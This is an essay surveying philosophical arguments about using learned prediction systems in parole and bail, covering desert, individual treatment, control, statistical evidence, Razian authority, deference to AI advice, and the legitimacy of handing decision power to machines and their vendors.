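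Another objection is that the future is only partly predictable, because people commit some crimes on the spur of the moment and nobody can observe everything that affects a life. Companies also overstate what their tools can do. Epic, an American health software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

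Defenders reply that judges can't see the future either, and that Kleinberg and colleagues' bail forecasts were more accurate than judges' own. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, rejecting it because it makes some would mean jailing more people for no benefit. This reply is strong where the decision should depend only on risk, as New York's bail law required, but weaker for parole, where the board may also have been considering what the prisoner deserved.

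Kleinberg and colleagues also defended prediction with the example of an umbrella. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few decisions about people are like this. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city, but extra tutoring would help only the first. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise argues for studying how decisions affect people, rather than studying predictions in isolation.

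The objection most relevant to desert is that the weights depend only on predictive accuracy. The bystander's injury will count only if prisoners who injured someone are rearrested more or less often than others, and a kidney patient's urgent need only if it predicts the chosen outcome.

Designers can respond by building need or desert into the target, but someone has to choose the proportions, and the resulting mixture is hard to debate. A more promising response is to limit what the forecast can affect. A legislature could set the shortest and longest sentence that a robbery deserves, and let risk count only between those limits. This meets the objection, but only by leaving the judgement of desert to people.

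Wang and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they say instead that it fails on its own terms, meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. That claim is easier to defend, but it wouldn't apply to a tool that delivered all three. The remaining arguments are about what would still be wrong with such a tool.

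### Treating people as individuals

A common complaint about risk scores is that they judge a person by what other people did:

1. An institution making a grave decision about someone must treat that person as an individual.
2. A learned system judges people by what happened to others who resemble them.
3. To judge people in that way is not to treat them as individuals.
4. So institutions must not use learned systems to make grave decisions.

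The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects the third premise because, in his view, all judgement generalises. Suppose an insurer charges a skilled driver more because she owns a red sports car, and such cars have more accidents. She can ask the insurer to put a device in her car that records how she drives. The insurer can learn from her record only by comparing it with the records and accidents of other drivers, even though this seems to be an individual assessment. Similarly, a board member who trusts a prisoner's account of himself relies on experience of other people. Times Higher Education's *Stop and search the whole gang*, a review of Schauer's book on profiling, summarises his view that all evidence gets its significance from generalisations.

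Schauer is right about this, and generalising about people is often harmless. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a lost child in a shop who goes up to a stranger in uniform because she expects staff to be helpful. The child knows nothing about the stranger as an individual, but she does nothing wrong.

The demand for individual treatment must therefore mean something else, and Beeghly discusses two proposals. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson suggests that it requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and not belittling their ability to choose. Beeghly objects that, under Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal, a bigot raised in a closed sect might have no better information reasonably available,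 and so would count as treating the people he despises as individuals. This is a good objection to the proposal as a full account of what is wrong with stereotyping, but it matters less for a parole authority, which can get more information by asking the prisoner.

Many learned systems fail both tests. If the file has no field for a prisoner's plans, the system leaves out relevant information that he could easily provide. If his father's convictions count for more than his own last eight years, the system gives too little weight to what he has made of his life. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that most such rules have fixed inputs and can't accept a new kind of fact. A language model that reads the prisoner's letter could avoid this problem, so the argument is an objection to many existing tools but not to learned systems in general.

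### Control

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that parental neglect, domestic violence and the crimes of friends or relatives can all raise a person's risk score. This suggests a different argument:

1. Nobody should suffer a disadvantage because of something he or she could not control.
2. Learned systems put people at a disadvantage because of facts they could not control.
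3. So institutions should not use such systems, or should remove those facts from them.

American politicians have argued about who deserves to pay more for car insurance. Insurers found that people with poor credit scores make more claims, so they charged them more. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the dispute in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to The Society Pages. The insurers said the scores were fair because they predicted claims. Policymakers wanted to know why people had bad credit, and objected that the scores grouped irresponsible people with people who had done nothing wrong. Many states required exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child.

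In a later survey of 1,095 American adults, Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked which facts insurers and lenders could fairly use. She told respondents that every fact helped to predict claims or unpaid loans, but they still considered some uses much fairer than others. About 68% thought it fair for lenders to use credit scores, but only 36% thought it fair for car insurers to do so. Half accepted the use of data on how sharply people brake and turn, but only about 30% accepted data on when they drive. One respondent explained that "a person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

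The survey shows what people think is fair, which may differ from what is fair. Respondents cared whether people can control the facts used in a decision, but they also wanted those facts to have a sensible connection to it. They rated the use of grocery purchases about as badly as the use of race and sex, even though people choose their groceries.

The first premise is too strong as a general rule. An airline may turn away a pilot with failing eyesight, even though she can't help it, and merit often depends on talents that nobody chose. A hospital that gives a kidney to the sickest patient disadvantages someone else for being less ill. The premise is much more plausible for blame and punishment, because desert depends on what people have done. Imprisoning someone for longer because they were neglected as a child would add to their misfortune, and they could not have earned the extra time.

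Jorgensen defends a version of the premise limited to criminal law. She thinks treating people as individuals means sharing the benefits and burdens of the law fairly, and that one person's wrongdoing can't justify extra burdens on another. She therefore argues that predictors must be things people can deliberately control, which includes having a real chance to avoid them. A poor teenager, for example, can't simply move out of a high-crime neighbourhood. She concludes that this rules out most current uses of these tools for bail and street crime, though they might be acceptable against white-collar crime.

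### Changing the outcome by changing one's conduct

The argument about control concerns whether people were responsible for a fact. People also have an interest in being able to do something about it now:

1. People should be able to change what an institution does to them by changing their conduct.
2. Learned systems often rely on facts that nobody can change.
3. So institutions should not let such systems decide.

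This argument is separate from the test of control, as a prisoner's convictions show. He was responsible for them, so using them passes that test, but he cannot remove them now. Older risk tools relied heavily on such facts, including age at first arrest. Many newer ones add facts that can change, such as employment, drug use and the years since the last offence.

Taken literally, the first premise would rule out punishment, since a murderer can't undo the murder. It seems right that people must have had a fair chance to avoid the burden at some point, and that a decision about their future should respond to what they have done since. Dancy similarly argues that people have reason to want punishment to respond to their choices, both because of the results and for its own sake, provided that they have the knowledge and resources to choose differently. This condition matters because telling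 a credit applicant that moving house would improve her score is little use if she can't afford to move.

People may game such a system by changing what it measures without changing what it is supposed to predict. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and defendants can easily guess which answer is better for them. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if the measured fact is weakly connected to the real concern, people can change it easily, and changing it leaves the real concern untouched. A student who practises reasoning to improve her law-school test score also becomes a better candidate. Similarly, a prisoner who finishes a drug programme only to lower his score may still become sober.

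### When a 99% chance of guilt is not enough

Courts have long faced a version of the complaint that people are being judged by their group. Suppose a camera shows 100 prisoners in a yard. Ninety-nine attack a guard and one stands aside, but the picture is too blurred to identify him. If prosecutors charge one of the 100 at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99%. Most people think a court should not convict him on that evidence alone, yet courts do convict on the word of an eyewitness, who may well be less than 99% reliable.

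Philosophers disagree about why. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that an honest witness names the defendant because she saw him attack the guard, whereas the 99% figure has no causal connection to what he himself did. A guilty man's DNA is at the scene because he was there, so her account also explains why courts may accept DNA evidence even though experts express its strength as a probability.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that if the defendant were innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, but the statistic would have been the same. They add that courts have a practical reason to care about this difference, because if they convicted everyone in the yard on the statistic, a prisoner would gain nothing by standing aside. That is a good reason to reject such a policy, but it seems incomplete as an explanation, because convicting the man would still seem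 wrong if nobody ever heard about it.

Jorgensen suggests that harming someone requires confidence that is resilient as well as high, meaning that further evidence would be unlikely to overturn it. The 99% confidence isn't resilient, because a single guard who remembered the defendant standing by the wall could overturn it. But a reliable alibi may also overturn an eyewitness's testimony, so resilience seems to be a matter of degree.

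Others think the problem is one of respect. Jorgensen quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that we must judge a defendant as an agent who determines his own actions, even if his membership of a group makes crime likely. She also cites an American judge who rejected actuarial evidence at sentencing because evidence must point to behaviour for which the defendant is responsible.

A risk score closely resembles the figure for the yard, though it is usually far lower than 99%. A man who will reoffend and one who won't can have identical files. But a future crime can't yet have caused any evidence, so Thomson's explanation, applied unchanged, would also exclude a psychiatrist's forecast. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the evidence concerns something that could lead this prisoner to offend. A threat he has made against his former wife does, but his postcode hardly does.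 Even then, a forecast could at most justify precautions, and could not show that he is guilty of anything.

### Holding people responsible and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture, the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take to other people. When we resent an injury, feel grateful or forgive, we treat the other person as someone who can answer for what he does. Strawson called this the participant attitude. In the objective attitude, we see a person as something to manage, treat or train, as we might see someone with a severe delusion. Strawson thought we could take the objective attitude to anyone for a while, but doubted that we could take it to everyone all the time.

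If a prisoner tells the parole board that he is sorry, a member who holds him responsible will ask whether he means it and whether it is enough, given what he did. A forecasting system, by contrast, will count the apology only if prisoners who apologise are rearrested more or less often than others. If they were rearrested more often, his apology would lower his chances of release. In *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, Ravid (2026) warns that risk tools turn the person before the criminal law into "merely a predicted object".

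Forecasts therefore fit the objective attitude most naturally. A system trained to imitate the board's verdicts might give sincere apologies the same weight the board did, and its outputs would reflect the participant attitude of the people it learned from. But holding someone responsible also means addressing him and listening to his answer, and predicting how a board would respond to his apology does neither. A learned system could still help the people who are holding him responsible, for example by searching hundreds of pages for what he has done since the robbery, or by showing the board that it treated a similar prisoner more leniently last year.

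The objective attitude isn't always worse for the person concerned. A board that resents the robbery may keep a harmless man in prison for years, while a system that assesses only risk would release him. He might reasonably prefer the system, although his release would not mean that anyone had forgiven him or decided that he had served long enough.

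## Knowing better and having authority

A prisoner who would rather be judged by a risk tool than by a resentful board may be right that the tool judges better. But that alone wouldn't give the tool authority over him, because people can know better than others without being entitled to decide for them.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole is probably cancerous and ought to come out. She knows far more about skin than he does, so he has good reason to believe her, which makes her an epistemic authority for him. But he has no duty to obey her, and she must not operate if he refuses. The philosopher David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical expertise.

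A court has practical authority, which means it has the standing to issue directives that others have a duty to follow. If it orders a builder to pay a customer $5,000, he must pay unless he wins an appeal, even if he thinks the judge misread the contract. The order gives him a reason to pay, but he can still believe it is mistaken.

A parole machine could be used as either kind of authority. A board that believes the machine's forecast of an 18% risk treats the machine as an epistemic authority. If the rules oblige an official to refuse release whenever the machine's output is "refuse", the machine is being used as a practical authority.

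*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers the view that only beings capable of moral responsibility can have real authority. If that is right, and AI systems lack this capacity, a machine giving orders is like a child ordering about her older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey. The paper leaves open whether the view is correct. Even if it is, officials could still have a duty to follow a machine's output, just as drivers have a duty to stop at a red light. The duty would come from the people who made the law, and the machine would only signal what to do.

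### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authorities are justified by the service they provide, helping people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out the conditions of this account. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates it with a yacht club board that bans inflatable toys from the marina.

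The board's directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the members, such as their interest in a well-run marina. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. A ban that the chairman imposed to annoy a rival would fail this test. Under the normal justification thesis, the board's rule binds members if they will act better on their own reasons by following the board than by deciding for themselves. The board might meet this condition because it knows more about running a marina.

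A binding rule also replaces the members' own weighing of the reasons it covers. The board has already considered the case for and against toys, so members shouldn't keep reopening the question. Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* compares a colleague's request to attend a meeting with the boss's order to attend it. A busy employee can weigh the request against her other work, but the order settles the matter. Rules and orders have this effect only within the authority's jurisdiction, so the yacht club's board can't tell members whom to marry.

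Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. People shape their own lives partly by choosing their projects and relationships. Even if a computer program could reliably pick better spouses than people do, most of us would have good reason to treat its choice only as advice.

The prisoner never had the power to decide on his own release, so this condition doesn't protect a choice of his, though it might protect one that belongs to the community. Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, argues that for some government decisions, it matters more that the decision is our own, or that a responsible moral agent reached it, than that it is right. He thinks this depends on how people regard the decision, not on the nature of the decision itself. One country might therefore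 insist that humans decide on parole, while another treats it as a technical matter.

The dependence thesis is also a problem for learned systems. As Kirby explains it, a directive must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the subject's reasons. A system fitted to rearrest records does not try to weigh those reasons. Even if one replies that only the results matter, some individual decisions would still be hard to defend. For example, the system might refuse to release a prisoner because his family lives too far away to visit, which is not a reason to keep him in prison.

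### Authority over some cases only

Suppose a system makes the right decision in 92.5% of ordinary cases and 55% of unusual ones, while an official is right in 70% of both. A fifth of all cases are unusual. These are invented figures, and they assume that somebody can tell which decisions were right. In 1,000 cases, the numbers of right decisions would be:

| Who decides | 800 ordinary cases | 200 unusual cases | All cases |
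|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 560 | 140 | 700 (70%) |
| The system | 740 | 110 | 850 (85%) |
| The system in ordinary cases, the official in unusual ones | 740 | 140 | 880 (88%) |

The system is much better than the official overall, but he would do worse by following it in unusual cases. By Raz's test, it therefore has authority over him only in the other cases. The overall score of 85% offers little reassurance to a prisoner with an unusual history, because the system is only slightly more likely than a coin toss to decide his case correctly.

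The figures also show why Raz thinks a directive should replace the subject's own judgement. If the official and the system make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 264 of the ordinary cases, and the system will be right in 222 of those. An official who overruled it in a random half of these disagreements would reduce right decisions from 740 to 650. In unusual cases they will disagree 96 times, and the official will be right 63 times.

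Partial authority therefore depends on telling unusual cases from ordinary ones. Suppose the official recognises 120 of the 200 unusual cases, but also mistakes 120 ordinary ones for unusual. If he decides all 240 himself, he gains 18 right decisions and loses 27, so the total is 841, nine fewer than if the system had decided everything. He may also be tempted to call a case unusual because he dislikes the system's answer. A parole authority could prevent this by having him classify each file before he sees that answer.

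### Weighing the output or deferring to it

Some philosophers hold, much as Raz does about action, that a recognised expert's judgement should replace our own reasons for belief, because mixing in our own less reliable judgement will make us wrong more often. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities, but argues that users should weigh a system's output alongside their other evidence.

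He gives several reasons. A system may lack information that the user has, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it took everything into account. A human expert faced with a case beyond her knowledge may hesitate or contradict herself, but a system often gives no such warning. A doctor who gives up her own diagnosis for an unexplained one no longer has any medical grounds for what she believes. If she does this for years, she may lose the skill needed to notice the system's mistakes.

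Lange proposes that users defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This looks more like partial authority than weighing, since the user defers unless one of the exceptions applies. The practical difference between the two views may be small. An official who gave the system's answer its proper weight would follow it in most ordinary disagreements and depart from it only on strong evidence, such as a letter showing that the file had confused two prisoners. People who weigh the answer well should be at least as accurate as people who always defer to it, so the case for deference depends on how badly people weigh the system's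 answer against other evidence.

The exception for new evidence is the hardest to apply. An official who has met the prisoner always has evidence that the system lacked, so he could use this exception every time. The parole authority would need to check whether officials' departures from the system had led to better decisions. *Against Deference to Authority* makes a similar point about the law. It argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when necessary, probably leads to better outcomes than ruling out contrary reasons altogether.

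Lange's argument is only about what to believe. An official who treats the output as evidence, however strong, isn't obeying the machine.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Few people would object if a diner took the cook's word that a soup contains beef. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Philosophers have debated the reason since at least *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Moral deference is "pure" when it doesn't rest on the other person knowing more facts, for instance about how a farm treats its animals.

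One explanation is that deference can give people knowledge without understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, contrast telling someone that it is raining with pointing out of the window so that she sees the rain for herself. Either way she learns that it is raining, and the difference hardly matters. But someone who has only been told that a punishment is unjust may be unable to explain why, or to recognise a similar injustice next time. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also worry that people who rely on machines for moral answers will lose their moral skills, just as relying on GPS weakens people's sense of direction. They think this loss would be worse because moral skills, unlike map-reading, are valuable in themselves.

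*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to somebody no better placed to judge than we are. If that is the whole problem, it would disappear once we knew that a machine judged better than people, but nobody yet has a test to establish this.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that we should sometimes defer about morality because we have a duty to reduce our risk of acting wrongly. This argument is strongest when somebody else would suffer from our mistakes. A prisoner has little reason to care whether his case improves the official's moral understanding if it also makes him more likely to be wrongly refused release. But he does have an interest in whether the official understands the decision. An official who defers only about the risk of rearrest can still explain why he thinks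 that risk is too high. If he also defers about what the prisoner deserves, he may be unable to explain the decision.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports studies of how people respond to moral advice from language models on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice persuaded them just as much. In a second study, first receiving poor, off-topic advice from a language model did not change how much its later advice persuaded participants. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

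The researchers conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer whenever the advice seems good enough. This is a problem for both Raz's and Lange's accounts, because a system's track record is the main thing that could justify deferring to it, and these participants apparently ignored it. Officials deciding real cases might be more careful, because much more depends on their decisions.

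### Whose reasons the machine serves

In parole, the machine directs an official, but the decision affects a prisoner. The official has reasons to release prisoners who should be free and to keep the others in prison. If the machine helps him act better on those reasons, Raz's test supports his deferring to it. But the prisoner has reasons of his own, and the official's improved record doesn't show that the machine helps the prisoner act on them.

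The test may therefore justify the official's deference without justifying any power over the prisoner. Suppose a man asks an excellent adviser which of his neighbour's trees to cut down. If he is going to cut some down, he may be wise to follow the advice, but the adviser's excellence doesn't give the man a right to touch the trees.

Adams similarly argues that it is often rational to defer to someone who lacks the standing to demand it. A stranger who tells a smoker to stop may be correct, even by the smoker's own standards, but the smoker can still fairly ask what right the stranger has to tell him. Adams also stresses that people who defer become vulnerable to the authority's choices, a soldier far more than an employee who has to attend a meeting. In parole, the official defers to the machine, but the prisoner becomes vulnerable.

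Defenders of Raz can reply that a person's reasons go beyond self-interest. The prisoner has moral reasons not to endanger others and to accept a fair sentence, and he may be a poor judge of how dangerous he is. An accurate machine might help him act on those reasons, which could show that he ought to accept some of its refusals. However, the prison will keep him in whether or not he accepts them, and that use of force needs its own justification. Estlund separates the state's power to create duties from its moral permission to issue and enforce commands. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues more generally that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture the conditions for legitimate democratic authority.

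### Knowing that an authority is legitimate

Even a machine that helped the prisoner act on the reasons that apply to him would be of little use to him as an authority if he couldn't know that it did. Raz argues that people can reliably benefit from authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has it, so an authority's subjects must be able to know that it is legitimate.

Placani doubts that people can usually know whether an authority is legitimate. A good record may justify acting as if it were, without justifying the belief that it is. People may also be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. And "acting better on one's reasons" can be too vague for anyone to tell whether it has happened.

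The last problem is acute in parole. An authority can count how many released prisoners are rearrested, but it can't observe what those it refused to release would have done. The prisoner knows even less, since he may see only the decision in his own case.

Raz replies that people can rely partly on what others tell them, as they do for most of their beliefs. A patient can know that a drug is safe without having run the trials, and a prisoner could rely on independent auditors who had tested the machine. This is a good answer when the auditors can measure something, such as the accuracy of forecasts. It is less convincing when the question is what someone deserves, because the auditors might disagree for the same reasons as everyone else.

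Raz also says that people of normal capacities can in principle understand why a justified authority is justified. Kirby finds this obscure. Suppose the libertarian Robert Nozick's political theory were true, and John Rawls studied it at length and still rejected it. Kirby can't see in what sense Rawls could have accepted it "in principle", unless this means he could have accepted it had he been someone else, a standard that Kirby says his own dog would also meet.

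Kirby thinks Raz has to choose whether subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. If they must, following it is consistent with relying on their own judgement, but a government loses its authority over people who sincerely and persistently disagree with its values. If they needn't, the government keeps its authority, but some of its subjects will be following orders that their own judgement rejects. A prisoner who has studied the machine's record and still thinks it unjust would be one of them.

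A machine's authority is harder to assess when its abilities far exceed those of the people it judges. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Raz's account of authority requires subjects only to assess an authority's record, not to follow its reasoning. Rost argues that people might be unable to assess even the record of a superintelligent system. A parole tool that forecasts rearrest is far from such a system, and people can check its forecasts.

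### What makes you boss?

Estlund's objection applies even if everybody knows that the machine judges better. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should rule because they know what ought to be done. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he argues that the inference needs a further premise connecting knowledge with power.

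Estlund argues that a claim to superior knowledge can't justify power over people who reasonably doubt it. He uses religion to test the premise that those who know best should rule. If one religion were true, the premise would give that religion's followers authority over everybody who sincerely doubts it. Most people would reject this, even for a religion they believe themselves. Estlund gives no weight, however, to objections from vicious people, such as those who think their race should rule others. A prisoner's doubts about a parole machine could well be reasonable, particularly if experts share them.

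Accuracy still matters in Estlund's account. A jury's verdict is binding, within limits, even when it is mistaken, so a jailer may not free a convicted man because he privately thinks him innocent. But the verdict wouldn't have this force if juries decided by tossing coins. Their procedure needs some tendency to reach the truth, though it needn't be the most accurate one available. A machine would therefore not gain a jury's authority just by scoring higher.

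The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people around as much as a panel of experts would. In his reply, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses too, and said that he had asked seriously what makes someone a boss, since the question can sometimes be answered. A parole board therefore has to answer it as well. Its members can point to their appointment under the law, but a machine's test results are not an appointment.

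*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan can accept that expertise gives nobody a right to rule, because he relies on a different principle, that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. This principle gives the prisoner a reasonable objection to a board deciding his case if the board wrongly keeps many people in prison when a much more accurate method is available. But disqualifying the board wouldn't put the machine in its place, because somebody would still have to choose a replacement and might prefer a better board or a court.

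## Legitimacy and who may hand over the power

Whoever replaced a bad parole board with a machine would also be exercising power and need some right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions have largely neglected this right. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. A theory of legitimacy states the conditions under which one party may hold such power over another.

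In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests measuring power by how much it can do to a person, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it. A parole authority scores high on the first two, since a refusal can keep a prisoner locked up for years longer and determines where he sleeps and whom he sees. A company that sells one tool to many parole authorities scores high on the number of people subject to its power.

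Lazar also considers whether a machine could hold power itself. He thinks that if people effectively control a system, they hold the power and the system is their instrument. A system that learned its own rule, and works too fast and too widely for its makers to control, may be exercising power itself. A parole tool whose weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it looks more like an instrument. The prisoner's complaint should therefore go to people, but with a learned system it is often hard to say which people.

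### Being legitimate and seeming legitimate

Social scientists often call an institution legitimate when the public believes that it holds its power rightly, a usage that owes much to the sociologist Max Weber. This perceived legitimacy can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the public to make more such mistakes about automated decisions, because a computer's output looks objective, companies keep their systems secret, and people stop questioning an institution once they deal with it every day.

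Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, chooses to study whether the public believes AI systems are legitimate. He argues that people may reject even a well-behaved system if they can't see who made its rules or by what right. Social media companies, for example, let far more people publish but still faced anger about who had put them in charge of public speech. Governments therefore have good reason to care about perceived legitimacy, because a system that people resist will work badly. But even if nine in ten citizens approved of the parole machine, the prisoner could still ask whether they were right to approve of it.

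### Who holds the power, how they use it and for what

Stone and Mittelstadt use Lazar's three questions about any power: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency all concern how someone uses power. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with Estlund that using power well does not entitle anyone to hold it.

On this view, much of the criticism of automated decisions overlooks who should have the power to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that critics who attack a tool as inaccurate or unfair may imply that its owner would deserve the power once the faults were fixed. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues, whose objections to predictive optimisation are mostly of this kind, treat accuracy and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. Abiri makes a similar complaint about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's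 decisions about what users may post. The board can improve how Meta decides, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

How people use power and what they use it for still matter. Apartheid South Africa's government was illegitimate, but it was right to enforce the law against murder, because preventing murder mattered more than who prevented it. A legislature can also attach conditions to the power it grants. If a statute allows a parole authority to use only tools that pass an accuracy test, the authority exceeds its powers when it uses a tool that fails. So although accuracy cannot give a decision-maker legitimacy, it can be a condition of keeping it.

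### How automation moves power to vendors

Stone and Mittelstadt focus on cases where automation gives power to somebody new or gives existing officials a substantially different power. Bringing in a machine doesn't always raise a new question about who holds power. An employer that may lawfully hire and fire, for example, doesn't need new permission each time it changes its methods.

Their example is Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. When courts began to consult its scores about whom to detain before trial, they in effect gave a private firm some influence that had belonged to the state. The judges' own power changed as well, because they could now rest a decision on a calculation that neither they nor the defendant could follow. (A Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged this in court.)

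Whoever builds such a tool has influence through choices that look technical, such as what counts as reoffending, which facts to use, and how high a score must be before the tool flags someone. The imaginary tool described earlier flagged 140 of 200 future reoffenders and wrongly flagged 240 of 800 other prisoners. If a higher cut-off flagged 100 of the reoffenders and 120 of the others, it would spare 120 people a wrongful flag but miss 40 more who will reoffend. Somebody therefore has to decide whether sparing three prisoners who would not reoffend is worth missing one who would. Citizens disagree about that, and an engineer at the company may settle it without noticing that it is a political question.

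Training a machine to imitate past decisions spreads the power among more people. The law authorised past board members only to decide the cases in front of them, but the training turns their verdicts into a rule for prisoners who apply after those members have retired. Workers paid to label examples have even less standing, since nobody appointed them to make decisions about anyone. Each labeller has very little power over any one prisoner, but the person who writes the labellers' instructions may have considerable power.

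How much power vendors have gained in practice is uncertain. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on AI in courts and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly do what they would have done anyway, Northpointe's influence has been smaller than the criticism of COMPAS implies. That influence would grow if the score took effect by default or if judges could no longer depart from it.

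### Is there anything new to legitimise?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that automation creates a new demand for legitimacy. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, partly because this would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, his argument about legitimacy is that states use AI inside systems that were already coercive, such as courts and prisons, and that AI doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. He concludes, on their account, that whatever justified the coercion before should still justify it.

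Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a prisoner may face exactly as much coercion as before, but from somebody else or through a different kind of power, and that this new relationship needs its own justification.

The reply seems right about some vendors and wrong about others. A company that makes locks for a prison has a new part in holding people there, but nobody thinks it needs a mandate from the voters, because it doesn't affect who is locked up. A company that sets the cut-off for a risk score does affect who is locked up. Himmelreich's defenders could answer that outside psychiatrists have advised parole boards for decades without anyone electing them. But a psychiatrist reports on one prisoner at a time and the board can question her, whereas a cut-off applies to every prisoner at once and the board may not know that anyone chose it.

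The two sides disagree less about what to do. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt also want to rely on existing legislatures and regulators. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) are less conciliatory in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where they contend that eight arguments against democratising AI are all misconceptions.

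### Consent

If the prisoner had freely agreed to let the machine decide, he could hardly dispute its right to do so. Philosophers have long tried to justify the state's power by consent, since a person who chooses to give up some freedom is still directing his own life. But consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt find that consent to automated decisions is often neither.

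People often don't know that a system is assessing them, so they can't have agreed to it. Those who do know may not understand enough about its data and likely effects to make a considered choice. Better disclosure would help, but it wouldn't give anyone an alternative. A prisoner can avoid the parole authority only by staying in prison. A job applicant can refuse one employer's screening software, but if every employer in her trade uses such software, refusing it means leaving the trade. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the least likely to have given valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent might legitimise minor uses, where people can reasonably go without the service, but not serious ones.

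A prisoner who has not consented to a machine deciding their parole has not consented to a human parole board either. Either the board is also illegitimate, or its authority rests on something other than consent, which might also support a machine's authority.

A parole authority could seek real consent by letting each prisoner choose between the board and the machine. A prisoner who expects a fair hearing from the board would be choosing freely. But the prisoners with the strongest reason to choose the machine are those who expect the board to be prejudiced against them, and their consent would be the least voluntary because a prejudiced board is not a reasonable alternative. And no prisoner could consent for his future neighbours or the bystander he injured, who also have an interest in the decision.

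### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls thought a state could be legitimate without everyone's consent if it exercised power under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable citizen would reject. He thought supporters of those essentials must be able to defend them with public reasons, drawn from common sense and uncontroversial science, and not from a religion or philosophy that other reasonable people don't share. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that this standard could also limit automated decisions.

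A learned system produces statistical patterns, for example that prisoners with few visitors are rearrested more often. Even if such a pattern is uncontroversial science, it becomes a reason to keep a particular prisoner locked up only when somebody adds a moral claim, such as that the state may hold people longer if they are more dangerous than most. The machine's training doesn't supply that claim. Citizens might all accept some version of it, since everyone has an interest in not being attacked, and still disagree about how much danger is enough and whether it is fair to count a lack of visitors.

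Stone and Mittelstadt think this kind of disagreement rules out public reason as a general test. Rawls meant it for fundamental questions, such as basic rights, on which citizens agree enough for shared reasons to settle them. The design of a risk tool depends on narrower questions, including how to weigh wrongful detention against missed reoffenders. Reasonable people differ on these because they disagree about what prison does to families, work and mental health. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions where a system has become part of society's basic structure, a possibility Iason Gabriel has raised, or where it governs a fairly uniform group, such as members of a profession.

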